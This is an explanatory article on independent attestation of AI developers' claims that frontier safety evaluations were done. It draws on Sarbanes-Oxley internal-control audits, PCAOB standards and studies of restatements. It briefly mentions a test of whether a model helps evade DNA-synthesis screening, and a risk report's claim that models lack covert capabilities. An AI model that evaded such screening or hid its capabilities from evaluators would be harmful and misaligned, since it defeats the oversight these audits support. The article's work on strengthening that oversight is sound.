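# Third-party attestation of AI developers' claims that safety evaluations were completed

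## What it means to attest that a safety evaluation was done

Third-party attestation of a safety evaluation is a report in which an independent party states whether an AI developer tested a model the way the developer says it did. Developers of the most capable ("frontier") models publish many claims about their testing, and outsiders can rarely check them. Financial reporting had a similar problem. Since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, US law has required outside auditors of many public companies to report on internal controls, the procedures that prevent errors in the accounts or catch them in time. These audit reports are probably the closest working precedent for attestation in AI.

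### Evaluations, frameworks and claims

A safety evaluation tests whether a model has an ability that could cause serious harm, such as helping an amateur produce a pathogen or breaking into computer systems. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes how the biosecurity group tested OpenAI's flagship model in the weeks before its release in November 2026. The model scored about 61% on hard virology questions, against an expert baseline of 21.6%. SecureBio also gave the model longer tasks to carry out as an agent, such as getting a sequence past the screening that guards commercial DNA synthesis. It measured how often the model refused hazardous requests, and its virologists questioned the model by hand.

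Scores like these depend on elicitation, which is testers' effort to bring out a model's full ability through prompts, tools, fine-tuning and repeated attempts. A model that fails a task on one try without tools may complete it on the tenth try with them. A serious evaluation therefore has a protocol, a written procedure that fixes the model, tasks, tools, elicitation effort, scoring and thresholds.

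Developers run these tests because their safety frameworks call for them. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a threshold. According to *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, the developer usually starts by testing whether the model crosses a capability threshold. If it does, the developer adds safeguards and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets one biological threshold at a model that could significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and use a weapon with catastrophic potential. A higher threshold covers a model that could replace the world-leading specialists whom a well-funded weapons team would otherwise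 have to recruit. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate sets of biological evaluations for OpenAI's High and Critical levels.

Most claims about results appear in system cards, the long documents that developers publish alongside a new model. These claims can be short. In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) summarized a whole testing effort on three models in one sentence: "None of them reach our High threshold in AI Self-Improvement." Such a sentence can matter a good deal, since four months later a newer model had reached that threshold, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reported.

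Anthropic also publishes risk reports every three to six months, covering all its deployed models and some internal ones. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic presents its case on misaligned models as numbered claims, the first of which is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Other claims appear in legally required documents. Anthropic addresses its duties under California's SB 53, a law on frontier developers, in compliance documents separate from its scaling policy. All these documents give the public more information, but the research organisation GovAI observed in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the roadmaps and risk reports "still largely rely on self-reporting."

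### The parts of an attestation

Suppose a developer writes in a system card: "Before release we ran our biological-risk evaluations on the final model with full elicitation, and it stayed below our threshold." Accountants already have terms for everything an outsider would need to vouch for this claim. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2022), the Malaysian edition of an international standard for assurance on matters other than past accounts, defines them.

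The developer is the responsible party, meaning that it answers for the thing under examination. Its claim is the published sentence saying that the safety evaluation was done. The criteria for judging the claim are the evaluation protocol and the threshold in it. An independent practitioner gathers evidence, such as logs, configuration files and score sheets, and has to consider both its quantity and its quality. The practitioner then states a conclusion in a written report for intended users other than the responsible party, perhaps a regulator, an insurer or a hospital deciding whether to buy. Work that lacks any of these parts is not an attestation. A consultant's private advice to the developer, for instance, doesn't qualify because it has no outside user.

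An AI attestation is most likely to fail because of its criteria. Under the standard, a practitioner may take on the work only if the criteria are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, and will be available to the intended users. "Full elicitation" does not meet these requirements unless the protocol specifies how many attempts, which tools and how much fine-tuning. The developer's safety framework may not provide that detail. Anthropic concedes in its framework that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold.

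Public access is also a problem, because a detailed biology protocol could help someone who wants to cause harm. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that companies already withhold details of their chemical and biological threat models for this reason. Perhaps the best compromise is a restricted report for a regulator and a public summary of what the protocol required.

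The standard also requires the practitioner to decline the job if the developer limits the work so tightly that the practitioner expects to reach no conclusion, unless the law requires the practitioner to accept.

### Reasonable and limited assurance

An attestation can provide reasonable or limited assurance. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner reduces the risk of approving a false claim to an acceptably low level and gives a positive opinion, such as "the developer followed its protocol in all material respects." For limited assurance, the practitioner does less work, accepts a higher risk, and reports only whether anything came to their attention to suggest that the claim is materially wrong. A hurried reader could easily confuse the two.

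Limited and reasonable assurance require very different work. Under the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' text, a practitioner giving limited assurance has to consider the process that produced the claim. One giving reasonable assurance has to examine the internal controls over that process, and cannot do so just by asking the staff. If other checks cannot supply enough evidence, the practitioner must also test whether the controls operated. That condition probably applies to most AI evaluations, because an auditor who arrives after the release did not watch the runs, and how far the auditor can trust the logs depends on the controls that stop people from editing them.

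For the fictional claim, limited assurance might mean reading the protocol and results, interviewing the evaluation team and following up on anything that looks odd. For reasonable assurance, the auditor would also trace the tested model through the developer's systems, check who could alter the records and repeat some of the scoring. Even then, the auditor could miss errors, and especially fraud. Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels specific to AI companies, and expect audits at the lower two to be better at finding honest mistakes than deliberate deception.

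### Was the protocol followed, was it any good, and is the model safe?

Any combination of answers to these questions is possible, though the questions are easy to confuse when reading a system card. For example, a developer can carry out a weak test exactly as specified, or make mistakes in running an excellent test on a model that happens to be harmless.

The Frontier Model Forum roughly divides outside checks on a developer's own evaluations into three kinds. In replication testing, assessors re-run evaluations to check whether the results hold up. In a methodology review, they ask whether the tests measure the right thing. For example, they might ask whether questions about pathogens measure the ability to make a weapon or only general knowledge of microbiology, or whether a hacking exercise measures real offensive skill or only a knack for puzzles. In a holistic review, they follow the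 reasoning from the results to the conclusion about safety. A methodology review cannot replace a check on how the test was run because, as the Forum acknowledges, it cannot catch errors that arise only when somebody runs the test.

Attestation of the fictional claim covers whether the developer followed its protocol and reported the outcome truthfully. An auditor could in principle also attest to the quality of the protocol, but that would require an agreed standard for good protocols, and the Frontier Model Forum reports a lack of technical standards for frontier capability evaluations. Attesting to the model's safety would be harder still, because safety depends on the safeguards, on who uses the model and on dangers that nobody thought to test for. In its own policy, Anthropic promises a roughly annual third-party review of "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes," and provides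 separately for outside experts to criticise its reasoning about risk.

Auditors need to establish whether an evaluation was carried out as described because judgments about the test's quality and the model's safety depend on it. A biologist who finds the protocol excellent has learned nothing about the model if the developer ran only half of it, and errors in the scores weaken any safety argument based on them. Records can also settle whether the developer followed the protocol, whereas experts may disagree for years about whether a test captures what matters. It is still fair to object that this leaves auditors with the least interesting question. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to set their own metrics instead of validating whatever approach the company chose. They also warn that an audit can be right about what it examined and still wrong about the company's overall risk.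 That warning is sound, and many people will take "independently attested" in a launch announcement to mean "safe."

### Seven assertions in one sentence

An auditor cannot check the fictional claim as a single thing. It has to break the sentence into assertions, components specific enough for evidence to confirm or refute:

1. The evaluation took place.
2. It came before the decision to release.
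3. The model tested was the model released.
4. The tools and effort matched the protocol.
5. The scoring was correct.
6. The developer reported every relevant run.
7. The result reached the people who decided.

The claim "It stayed below our threshold" is not numbered as a separate assertion because it can be checked from the others. If the protocol fixed the threshold in advance and the assertions about effort, scoring and reporting all hold, checking the claim only requires comparing the reported result with the threshold.

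SecureBio's dates suggest that checking whether the tested model was the released one is more than a formality. The group got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26 and received updated launch candidates on November 6, and OpenAI released the model on November 17. The variants shared the same trained network but had different safeguards. With the separate biological filters switched off, an early variant refused 2.1% of requests in the screening-evasion test. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. At some point in those three weeks, someone inside the company could have called either variant "the final model". Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors develop statistical signatures of models to confirm that the model they examined is the one deployed.

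Elicitation effort deserves particular suspicion because weak elicitation produces low scores, and a developer with a launch date hopes for low scores. Effort can also fall short without any bad intent. Anthropic (2026) disclosed on its policy page that some of its early evaluations lacked basic elicitation techniques.

Scoring is partly a matter of convention. SecureBio's 61% figure excludes questions the model refused to answer, which makes sense for measuring knowledge, but counting refusals as failures could produce a lower score from the same transcripts. The auditor's job is to check that the scoring followed the protocol's rule.

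The assertion that every run was reported may be the hardest to support. A developer might run the test five times, get scores on both sides of the threshold and publish only the lowest. Its claim about that run would be true, but leaving out the others would still be a misstatement under the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' definition, which includes omissions, deliberate or not. To rule this out, the auditor needs evidence that no other runs exist, which the results folder cannot provide. Records of how the company used its computing hardware might provide it, and Brundage and colleagues include such records in the access they want for audits at their second level.

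The remaining assertions mostly need an evidence trail, meaning records made at the time that let an outsider reconstruct who did what and when. Some developers have at least described where the paperwork should go. At Anthropic, a risk report goes, with the internal criticism of it, to the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer for approval, and then to the board and a trust that helps oversee the company. An auditor could compare the date of each delivery with the date of the decision.

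### Evaluator and auditor

An auditor checks a developer's claim that it evaluated a model, whereas an evaluator tests the model itself. SecureBio was an evaluator. Its findings cover what GPT-6.2 Astra could do and would refuse to do, but they don't establish whether OpenAI ran its own biological evaluations the way its system card describes. Accountants make a similar distinction between a direct engagement, in which the practitioner does the measuring, and an attestation engagement, in which the practitioner checks someone else's measurement. Brundage and colleagues call roughly the same two activities "evaluation" and "verification", though what they call a frontier AI audit includes both.

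An evaluator needs access to the developer's model, ideally with the safeguards off, and time to work on it. An auditor needs records and interviews, and needs the model only to re-perform the evaluation.

The roles of evaluator and auditor overlap when an outsider repeats a developer's test, but they use the result differently. Suppose a developer reports a score of 40% and the outsider gets 55%. An evaluator would treat the 55% as a finding about the model's ability, while an auditor would try to explain the difference, which could come from testing a different variant, allowing more attempts, a scoring error or chance. Chance is a real possibility because frontier models do not give identical answers each time, a limit on replication that the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges. The auditor would therefore have to decide, before seeing the result, how much variation to tolerate.

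Evaluators also make procedural claims. SecureBio states which variants it had access to and when, and that it kept control of its methods while taking OpenAI's suggestions on elicitation. It also reviewed its own assessment against AEF-1, a standard for transparent independent assessments. An auditor could check these claims in the same way as the developer's.

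## How accountants attest to internal controls under Section 404

Section 404 of the *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* requires the managers of a US public company to assess its internal controls over financial reporting every year, and at larger companies it also requires an outside auditor to report on them. Congress passed the Act after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. Typical controls are a second signature on large payments and a monthly comparison of the company's ledger with its bank statements. The *Guide to Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2019), published by the audit firms' association, the Center for Audit Quality, lists arithmetic mistakes, misapplied accounting rules and fraud as problems that controls should address.

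### What executives sign and what auditors add

Under Section 302, the chief executive and chief financial officer sign a certificate for every annual and quarterly report, stating that they have reviewed the report, that to their knowledge it contains no material falsehood or misleading omission, and that the accounts fairly present the company's condition. "Material" means, roughly, large enough to matter to an investor. The officers also take responsibility for the internal controls and state that they evaluated them within the previous 90 days. They must tell the auditor and the audit committee (the directors who oversee the accounts) about serious control problems and about any fraud, however small, by managers or by employees with a significant role in the controls.

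Section 906 requires a similar certificate and sets criminal penalties for false certification. An officer who knowingly certifies a non-compliant report faces up to 10 years in prison and a $1 million fine. If the false certification is willful, the maximums rise to 20 years and $5 million.

Section 404(a) requires management to publish an assessment of the controls as of the end of the fiscal year. Section 404(b) requires the firm that audits the accounts to "attest to, and report on" that assessment as part of the audit engagement. Under *AS 2201*, the PCAOB's auditing standard for this work, the auditor gives its own opinion on whether the controls are effective, not just on management's assessment. Management must confirm in writing that it did not rely on the auditor's tests to reach its conclusion, because otherwise both reports would rest on the same work.

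Management and the auditor have to evaluate the company's controls against the same recognised framework. The PCAOB's model report uses the framework from COSO, a committee of accounting and finance bodies, as its example.

### Which companies need an auditor's report

Many public companies are exempt from 404(b). The current text of Section 404 on govinfo exempts "emerging growth companies," which are mostly recently listed companies with annual revenue below $1.235 billion. Section 404(c), in FindLaw's *15 U.S.C. § 7262*, exempts companies that are neither "large accelerated filers" nor "accelerated filers," two SEC categories based largely on public float, the market value of the shares that outside investors hold. Exempt companies must still give investors management's assessment under 404(a), but no auditor attests to it. Their investors therefore rely on the company's own assessment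 of its controls, much like readers of a system card rely on the AI developer's own account of its safety evaluations.

Because Congress borrowed the categories in 404(c) from an SEC rule, the SEC can change who is exempt by redefining them. It proposed to do so on May 19, 2026. Goodwin's *SEC Proposes to Simplify Filer Status for Public Companies* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the threshold for a large accelerated filer would rise from $700 million to $2 billion in public float for two consecutive years. Every company below it would be exempt from the auditor's attestation. Venable's *SEC Proposes Public Company Reporting Reform* (2026) adds that a company would also need at least 60 months of public reporting before the requirement applied. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SEC Proposes Rules Simplifying Filer Status Determinations and Increasing Disclosure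 Accommodations* explains that emerging growth status would remain because Congress created it by statute.

The SEC estimates that the proposal would raise the share of registrants outside the attestation categories from 51.9% to 80.7% (Gibson Dunn, *SEC Proposes Amendments to Streamline and Recalibrate Filer Status Determinations*), but that the affected companies hold only 6.5% of total public float (Cooley, *SEC Proposes Simplified Filer Status Rules and Expanded Disclosure Accommodations*, 2026). In a comment letter to the SEC, the law professor George Georgiev (2026) objected that Congress had designed emerging growth status as a temporary on-ramp, whereas the proposal would make lighter duties the permanent default. He also doubted that Section 404(c) gives the SEC the authority to make so large a change. The SEC had not adopted the proposal by late October 2026.

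A size threshold is defensible for financial reporting because shareholders can lose no more than their shares are worth. It would be harder to defend for AI, because a developer with a small market value could still release a dangerous model.

### The PCAOB

The Act created the PCAOB to oversee the auditors. It is a nonprofit corporation outside the government, with five full-time members appointed by the SEC. Exactly two must be current or former certified public accountants, and no member may take payments from an accounting firm, apart from fixed retirement income. Congress later extended the PCAOB's oversight to audits of brokers and dealers.

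The PCAOB registers, inspects and disciplines audit firms and writes the standards for their work. The SEC approves its rules and budget. A separate nonprofit, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, writes the accounting rules that companies follow. NTIA's *Financial Assurance* (2024), part of a US government report on AI accountability, describes this arrangement and collects proposals for copying it in AI. Some commenters wanted an oversight board for AI auditors. Others wanted public companies to assess their controls over AI risk every year and have an auditor attest to the assessment, much as Section 404 requires for controls over financial reporting.

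Each year the PCAOB inspects the firms that audit more than 100 public companies, and it inspects the rest at least once every three years. Inspectors review selected audits and examine the firm's quality control. Congress made part of each inspection report public, but criticism of a firm's quality control stays private if the firm fixes the problem to the PCAOB's satisfaction within 12 months. If a firm refuses to hand over its papers in an investigation, the PCAOB can revoke its registration.

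The SEC gave final approval on November 2, 2026, to the PCAOB's quality control standard for audit firms, which takes effect on December 15, Bramwell (2026) reported in *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*.

### Choosing the controls to test

An auditor of a company that sells $400 million worth of industrial pumps a year might treat any error above $4 million as material. The auditor can't test all of the company's hundreds of controls and doesn't need to, because AS 2201 prescribes a top-down approach that starts with the whole company and narrows to the places where a material error could arise.

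The top level of controls covers the whole company. The auditor has to judge whether senior managers encourage honest reporting and whether the board or audit committee really exercises oversight. The auditor must also examine the year-end process, in which staff make manual adjustments to the books, and should consider whether executives could override other controls. Good company-wide controls can reduce the testing needed at lower levels. If the finance director compares total shipments with total revenue every month, closely enough to notice a $1 million gap, the auditor may not need to test every control over individual sales.

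The auditor then picks the significant accounts and the assertions about them that could be materially wrong. Accounting has standard types of assertion, including existence (the sale happened), completeness (nothing is missing) and valuation (the amount is right). The claim that a developer reported every relevant evaluation run is an assertion of completeness. At this stage the auditor asks what could go wrong if there were no controls. At the pump company, staff could invent sales or record them too early, so the existence of revenue matters. Petty cash probably doesn't matter, since no error there could approach $4 million.

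The auditor then performs a walkthrough, following one transaction from its origin to the financial records and using the same documents and software as the staff. For a pump sale, that means tracing a customer's order through the credit check, the shipping record and the invoice to the ledger. Suppose the main control is that a clerk matches each invoice to a signed shipping record before releasing it. The auditor asks the clerk to explain the procedure, and also asks what happens when the shipping record is missing or a sales manager is in a hurry. These questions can expose gaps that aren't apparent from the written procedure.

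### Testing design and operation

The auditor tests a control's design by asking whether it would prevent or catch a material error if competent people carried it out as written. For example, suppose a clerk checks sales against shipping records before approving them. This control has a design flaw if the same clerk can create shipping records, because the clerk could then invent a sale and approve it. A walkthrough usually gives the auditor enough evidence to judge the design.

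Testing a control's operation means finding out whether people carried it out and had the authority and skill to do so. The PCAOB ranks the testing methods by the evidence they ordinarily produce, from weakest to strongest: asking staff, watching them work, inspecting documents, and re-performing the control. Asking staff is never enough by itself. To re-perform the invoice control, the auditor would take a past invoice, find the shipping record and match the two again. The auditor needs more evidence to conclude that a control works than to conclude that it doesn't, which makes sense because a few failures can be enough to show that it doesn't.

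If the auditor tests controls in September and reports as of December 31, it has to decide what further evidence it needs for the last three months. It should also vary its tests from year to year so that the company can't predict them.

Auditors can reduce this work by using tests done by the company's internal auditors, provided those people are competent and objective, but they must do more themselves as the risk rises. Once they have tested a fully automated control, they can also rely on it in later years without repeating the test, after confirming that the software has not changed and that the company still controls who can alter it. This shortcut could suit AI evaluations, which run largely on automated pipelines, although those pipelines probably change much more often than billing software does.

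### How many tests are enough

AS 2201 calls for more evidence as the risk rises but sets no sample sizes. Elementary probability shows that a small sample can establish little.

Suppose the clerk skips the check on a fraction *p* of invoices, and the auditor picks *n* invoices at random. Each invoice has a probability of 1 − *p* of having had the check. The chance that the auditor finds no failure at all is therefore

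(1 − *p*)^*n*

If a clerk skips the check on 5% of invoices, an auditor who tests 25 invoices has a 0.95^25, or about 28%, chance of finding no failures. To bring that chance below 5%, the auditor needs to test at least 59 invoices, since ln(0.05)/ln(0.95) is about 58.4.

| True failure rate | Chance that 25 tests show no failure | Chance that 59 tests show no failure | Clean tests needed to bring the chance under 5% |
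|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 78% | 55% | 299 |
| 5% | 28% | 4.8% | 59 |
| 10% | 7% | 0.2% | 29 |

The 28% is the chance of a clean sample if the control fails 5% of the time, not the chance that the control is bad. The auditor also has evidence from the walkthrough, earlier audits and the company-wide controls. A control can be effective without being perfect, since the PCAOB accepts that occasional deviations may not matter. But an auditor who decides in advance to accept one failure needs 93 tests, instead of 59, for the same protection against a 5% failure rate.

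The formula assumes that the sample is random and that failures are independent of one another. If the clerk skips checks only in the last week of each quarter, when the sales team is chasing its targets, a sample from other weeks will find nothing. If the company chooses which invoices the auditor sees, the calculation is invalid. The formula also assumes that the auditor will recognise a failure, which a good forgery could prevent.

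Auditors of AI evaluations more often have too few cases to test. A developer that releases six models in a year runs its release procedure six times. An auditor can check all six and learn what happened in each, but six successes are weak evidence that the procedure is reliable. A procedure that fails 39% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of succeeding six times in a row.

### Grading the failures

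The PCAOB has three grades for the problems an auditor finds. A deficiency exists when the design or operation of a control does not let staff prevent or detect errors in time. A significant deficiency is serious enough to deserve attention from the people who oversee the company's reporting. A material weakness is a deficiency, or a combination of them, that leaves a reasonable possibility that a material error will not be prevented or detected in time. An error can be reasonably possible without being more likely than not.

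The grade depends on how likely an error is and how large it could be, not on whether one has occurred. If the pump company's clerk sometimes forgets to match invoices for spare parts worth $200,000 a year, that is probably a simple deficiency, because the sum is far below $4 million. If the clerk can both create shipping records and release invoices on $90 million of sales, the auditor may well have found a material weakness even if every sale was real. The finance director's monthly comparison could make the grade less severe, but only if it works and is precise enough to catch a material error. Several deficiencies in the same account may together amount to a material weakness.

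Findings that are each, by themselves, a warning sign of weak internal controls include fraud of any size by senior management, a correction of material errors in published accounts, an ineffective audit committee, and a material error that the auditor found but the company's own controls would have missed.

The grade also determines who is told about the problem. The auditor reports all known deficiencies in writing to management, and significant ones to the audit committee too, but only a material weakness must appear in the auditor's public report. This gives the company a strong reason to argue that a problem is only a significant deficiency, and the grading depends heavily on judgment. The auditor doesn't have to search for deficiencies less severe than a material weakness, so it is not allowed to issue a report stating that it noted none.

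### Why one material weakness forces an adverse opinion

If the auditor finds even one material weakness, it must give an adverse opinion, which states that the company did not maintain effective internal control. The only exception is when the company has restricted the auditor's work, for example because management refused to sign its written statements. The auditor must then withdraw or decline to give an opinion.

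By definition, a company with a material weakness cannot have effective internal control, even if its accounts are correct. Effective control provides reasonable assurance that the accounts are reliable, and a material weakness leaves a reasonable possibility that they contain a material error. Accounts can still be correct by luck or because the auditor intervened.

Suppose the pump company counts some sales twice and overstates its revenue by $10 million. The auditor notices, and the company corrects the figure before publication, so the auditor can give a clean opinion on the accounts. But the company's controls missed the error, and the PCAOB does not count the auditor's work as part of those controls. The auditor would very likely have to give an adverse opinion on the controls, describe the weakness and state whether it affected the opinion on the accounts.

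For the same reason, an auditor has to test the controls directly and cannot infer that they work from finding no errors in the accounts. It would be an equivalent mistake to conclude that an AI developer's evaluation process is sound because its models have not yet caused a disaster.

Under the strict rule, a company with one badly supervised account gets the same adverse opinion as one whose executives override all its controls, and readers have to look at the description to tell the two apart. But the rule also stops the company and the auditor from negotiating a softer opinion once they agree on how severe the weakness is.

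A more serious limitation for AI is that the opinion covers the controls as of the end of the fiscal year. A company that finds a weakness in June can replace the faulty control, run the new one long enough for the auditor to test it, and still get a clean opinion as of December. That suits investors who want to know whether they can trust the next set of accounts, but the reader of a system card wants to know whether the controls worked in the weeks when the developer tested that model. When auditors want to do less checking of the accounts because the controls are good, they need evidence that the controls worked throughout the period they are relying on. An attestation of a safety evaluation would need the same kind of evidence for the whole testing period.

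Even when the auditor's opinion is clean, the report has to state that internal control may fail to prevent or detect errors, and that controls working now may deteriorate later. People can also get around good controls by colluding, and executives can override them.

### The auditor's own records

Auditors, like the companies they audit, must keep evidence of their work. Under the PCAOB's audit documentation standard, *AS 1215*, an experienced auditor with no connection to the job must be able to tell from the papers alone what was done, when, how extensively and with what result, and who did and reviewed each piece of work. That auditor should also have studied the company's industry, so the papers don't have to explain the basics.

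Auditors' working papers must identify the items they inspected, for example by recording that they started at invoice 452 and took every 40th one after it, so that another auditor can pull the same invoices. To keep auditors from discarding evidence that doesn't fit, the papers must also include significant information that contradicts the final conclusion and show how the team dealt with it. If team members disagreed about an important conclusion, the papers must record the disagreement and how they resolved it.

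If the audit papers later turn out to have a gap, the auditor needs persuasive evidence that it did the work, and an oral explanation alone is not enough. California is stricter, because *CA Bus and Prof Code Section 5097* (Public.Law) creates a presumption that the auditor did not do any work it failed to document, and the auditor has to prove otherwise.

The auditor must keep its working papers for seven years. It has 14 days after releasing its report to assemble the final file, down from 45 days previously, according to the SEC's notice on the rule. After the deadline, the auditor may add to the file but not remove anything, and each addition needs a date, a name and a reason. The shorter deadline leaves less time to alter the record after a problem emerges. An AI developer would face the same risk, since someone could fill in missing evaluation records after learning that an auditor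 was coming.

Section 802 of the 2002 Act requires accountants to keep their audit papers for at least five years, and a knowing and willful violation carries up to 10 years in prison. Section 303 prohibits a company's officers and directors from misleading or coercing its auditor in order to make the accounts materially misleading.

Section 802 also created a broader offence, with a maximum sentence of 20 years, for anyone who knowingly destroys, alters or falsifies a record in order to obstruct a federal investigation or the proper administration of a matter within a federal agency's jurisdiction. An AI developer's employee who doctored evaluation logs to mislead a federal agency could plausibly fall under it. Deleting logs in a routine clean-up would not, because the offence requires intent to obstruct. An AI audit regime would therefore need its own rule on how long developers must keep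 evaluation records.

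## What two decades of studies found about Section 404

Section 404 took effect for larger companies in November 2004, and researchers have since used public filings to study how well it works. Many start from restatements, which companies publish to correct material errors in accounts they have already issued. Researchers can then check whether the company and its auditor had given any warning about the controls at the time.

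### How often the reports gave a warning

Rice and Weber (2011), in *How Effective is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, studied companies that had restated their accounts and whose controls had been weak when they made the original errors. Every company's control report should therefore have disclosed a weakness, but only 32.4% did. The other companies reported that their controls were effective, and their auditors agreed. The share that disclosed a weakness also fell over the study period.

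Rice and Weber later studied, with Biyu Wu, 659 companies that restated their accounts between November 2004 and the end of 2010. According to a press release from the American Accounting Association, 134 of the companies (20%) had reported a material weakness before restating. Another 314 admitted one only when they restated, and the remaining 211 did not admit one even then. If those 211 are excluded, the share that reported a weakness beforehand is 30%. That share does not seem to have improved much since. *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, cites a 2023 study in which 34% of companies that restated had received an adverse opinion on their controls beforehand.

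Auditors may catch more than a third of all material weaknesses, because studies that start from restatements can miss weaknesses that auditors reported and companies then fixed. Suppose 1,000 companies have a material weakness and auditors report it at 600 of them. Most of the 600 fix the problem and check their accounts with extra care, so only 60 later restate. Of the 400 companies with clean opinions, 120 later restate. A researcher who looks at the 180 companies that restated will find that auditors had reported a weakness at 60 of them, or a third, even though auditors caught 60% of the weaknesses.

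The sample could also be biased in the opposite direction, because a company whose errors are never discovered doesn't restate and so never enters it. Rice and Weber acknowledge that they cannot say whether their results hold for companies with weak controls that never restated. But the studies consistently found that when weak controls led to a restatement, the company and its auditor had usually told investors that the controls were fine.

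Auditors had reported material weaknesses before 36 (28%) of the 127 frauds in a 2017 study described by GAO. The researchers used 14,000 control opinions. One of them, Ege, told Accounting Today, in *Internal control weaknesses correlate with financial fraud*, that weakness reports mostly reflect accounting errors and "portend revelations of fraud only infrequently." An investor who sold every company with a reported weakness would have avoided more than a quarter of the known frauds, but most of the companies sold would not have committed fraud.

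### Who stays silent, and whether it pays

Rice and Weber found that companies were less likely to disclose their weaknesses if they were larger, needed outside capital or paid their auditor more for non-audit work. Disclosure was more common when the auditor had put in more effort and when the company had recently changed its auditor or managers. This pattern suggests that some of the nondisclosure was deliberate, or at least convenient, but doesn't prove it, because large companies also have more complicated controls, in which a weakness may be harder to find.

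Clients of the largest audit firms were also less likely to disclose, but Rice and Weber warn against reading much into that result because auditors influence which companies restate. If a good auditor stops most errors before publication, the few that get through will tend to be the ones nobody noticed.

*Why did management and auditors fail to identify ineffective internal controls* studies the same question in another sample. It compares 344 companies that disclosed a material weakness in their first Section 404 reports, for 2004, with 56 that disclosed one only when they amended those reports. Larger companies, clients of the Big Four audit firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) and companies with a higher ratio of non-audit fees were again more likely to have missed the weakness initially.

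In *Does SOX 404 Have Teeth?* (2015), Rice, Weber and Wu then examined whether companies were penalized for failing to disclose control weaknesses. Among companies that restated their accounts, they compared those that had disclosed a weakness with those that had claimed effective controls. The companies that had disclosed fared worse after the restatement, although the evidence was weaker for SEC sanctions than for other consequences. The researchers' explanation is that managers who have disclosed a weakness can't plausibly claim later that they didn't know about it. Plaintiffs can also use the earlier disclosure as evidence when the company restates.

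The companies that disclosed may have had worse problems to begin with, which would explain some of the difference. The sample also leaves out companies that disclosed a weakness, repaired it and never had to restate, and disclosure may have benefited them. But it also leaves out companies that stayed silent about a weakness and were never caught. Rice, Weber and Wu conclude that enforcement probably gives companies little incentive to comply, which may be why most restatements come from companies that had claimed effective controls.

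An AI developer could face the same incentive. If it admits that it ran an evaluation badly, critics and litigants can use the admission against it, while a competitor that stays silent about the same problem avoids this. An attestation regime would have to punish concealing a flaw more heavily than having one.

### Whether the outside auditor makes a difference

Larger companies had to start assessing their own controls at the same time as they started paying an auditor to attest to them, so just comparing the years before and after 2004 cannot separate the effect of the attestation from that of management's assessment. Small companies are more useful to researchers because the SEC let them delay compliance and Congress later permanently exempted many of them from the attestation.

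*The effect of SOX section 404* (Iliev, 2010) compared companies on either side of a size threshold. US companies with a public float under $75 million could postpone all of Section 404's requirements. Companies just above and just below that line are similar, except that only the larger ones had to comply, so differences between them probably come from the law. Iliev found that compliance led companies to report more conservative earnings, with uncertain profits booked more slowly. It also imposed real costs and, on balance, lowered the market value of small companies.

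This is probably the cleanest design in the literature, but its results apply only to companies near the threshold, which may differ from a multinational, and to the early years, when the work was most expensive. For US companies, it measures the effect of Section 404 as a whole, because only foreign companies with a float under $700 million could delay the attestation without delaying the rest. And a fall in market value reflects what investors expected the law to do to the company, which may differ from its effect on lenders, employees or investors in other companies.

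*Do Control Effectiveness Disclosures Require SOX 404(b) Internal Control Audits?* (Kinney and Shepardson, 2011) compared several combinations of management reports and audits that regulators phased in for small companies between 2003 and 2008. Disclosure of material weaknesses rose substantially when small companies had their first control audit. These companies also had to produce their first management report, so the increase can't be attributed entirely to the audit.

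Management reports may achieve a good deal by themselves. *Is SOX 404(A) management internal control reporting an effective alternative* looks at companies worth less than $150 million. When the smallest of them had to start assessing their own controls, without an auditor's attestation, their likelihood of material misstatements fell more than at slightly larger companies that already had to do both. They also made less use of the accounting estimates that managers can adjust to flatter profits. But the smallest companies may have had more room to improve, since the larger ones had made their changes years earlier.

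Raw restatement rates don't settle the matter either. GAO reproduces SEC figures for 2014 to 2016, which exclude emerging growth companies from the other groups:

| Type of company | Auditor must attest? | Average yearly rate of material restatements |
|---|---|---|
| Small (non-accelerated filers) | No | 2.5% |
| Medium (accelerated filers) | Yes | 2.7% |
| Large (large accelerated filers) | Yes | 1.5% |
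| Emerging growth companies | No | 4.0% |

The small exempt companies had a slightly lower restatement rate than the medium-sized ones with an attestation. Emerging growth companies had the highest rate, but they are generally younger, and young companies tend to have less developed accounting systems. A low restatement rate can mean that companies made few errors or that nobody found them, and an auditor who examines the controls ought to find more errors.

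### What compliance costs

Auditors charge a single fee for auditing the accounts and the controls together, so few companies know what the attestation costs them. GAO estimated the cost using 98 companies that lost their exemption between 2019 and 2023. Their audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in the year attestation became compulsory. Fees had already risen by a median of $80,000 the year before, perhaps because some companies pay for a trial run, and they rose by another $47,000 the year after.

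Companies usually lose the exemption because they have grown, and growing companies pay more for audits anyway. GAO therefore also ran a regression that controlled for revenue, and found that non-exempt companies had 19% higher audit costs than exempt ones. GAO warns that its sample does not generalize to all public companies.

The requirement used to be more expensive. In one study that GAO reviewed, companies that became subject to attestation between 2004 and 2007 saw their fees rise more than 50% in the first year, compared with about 8% at companies that were already covered. In 2007 the PCAOB replaced its original standard with one that required less work.

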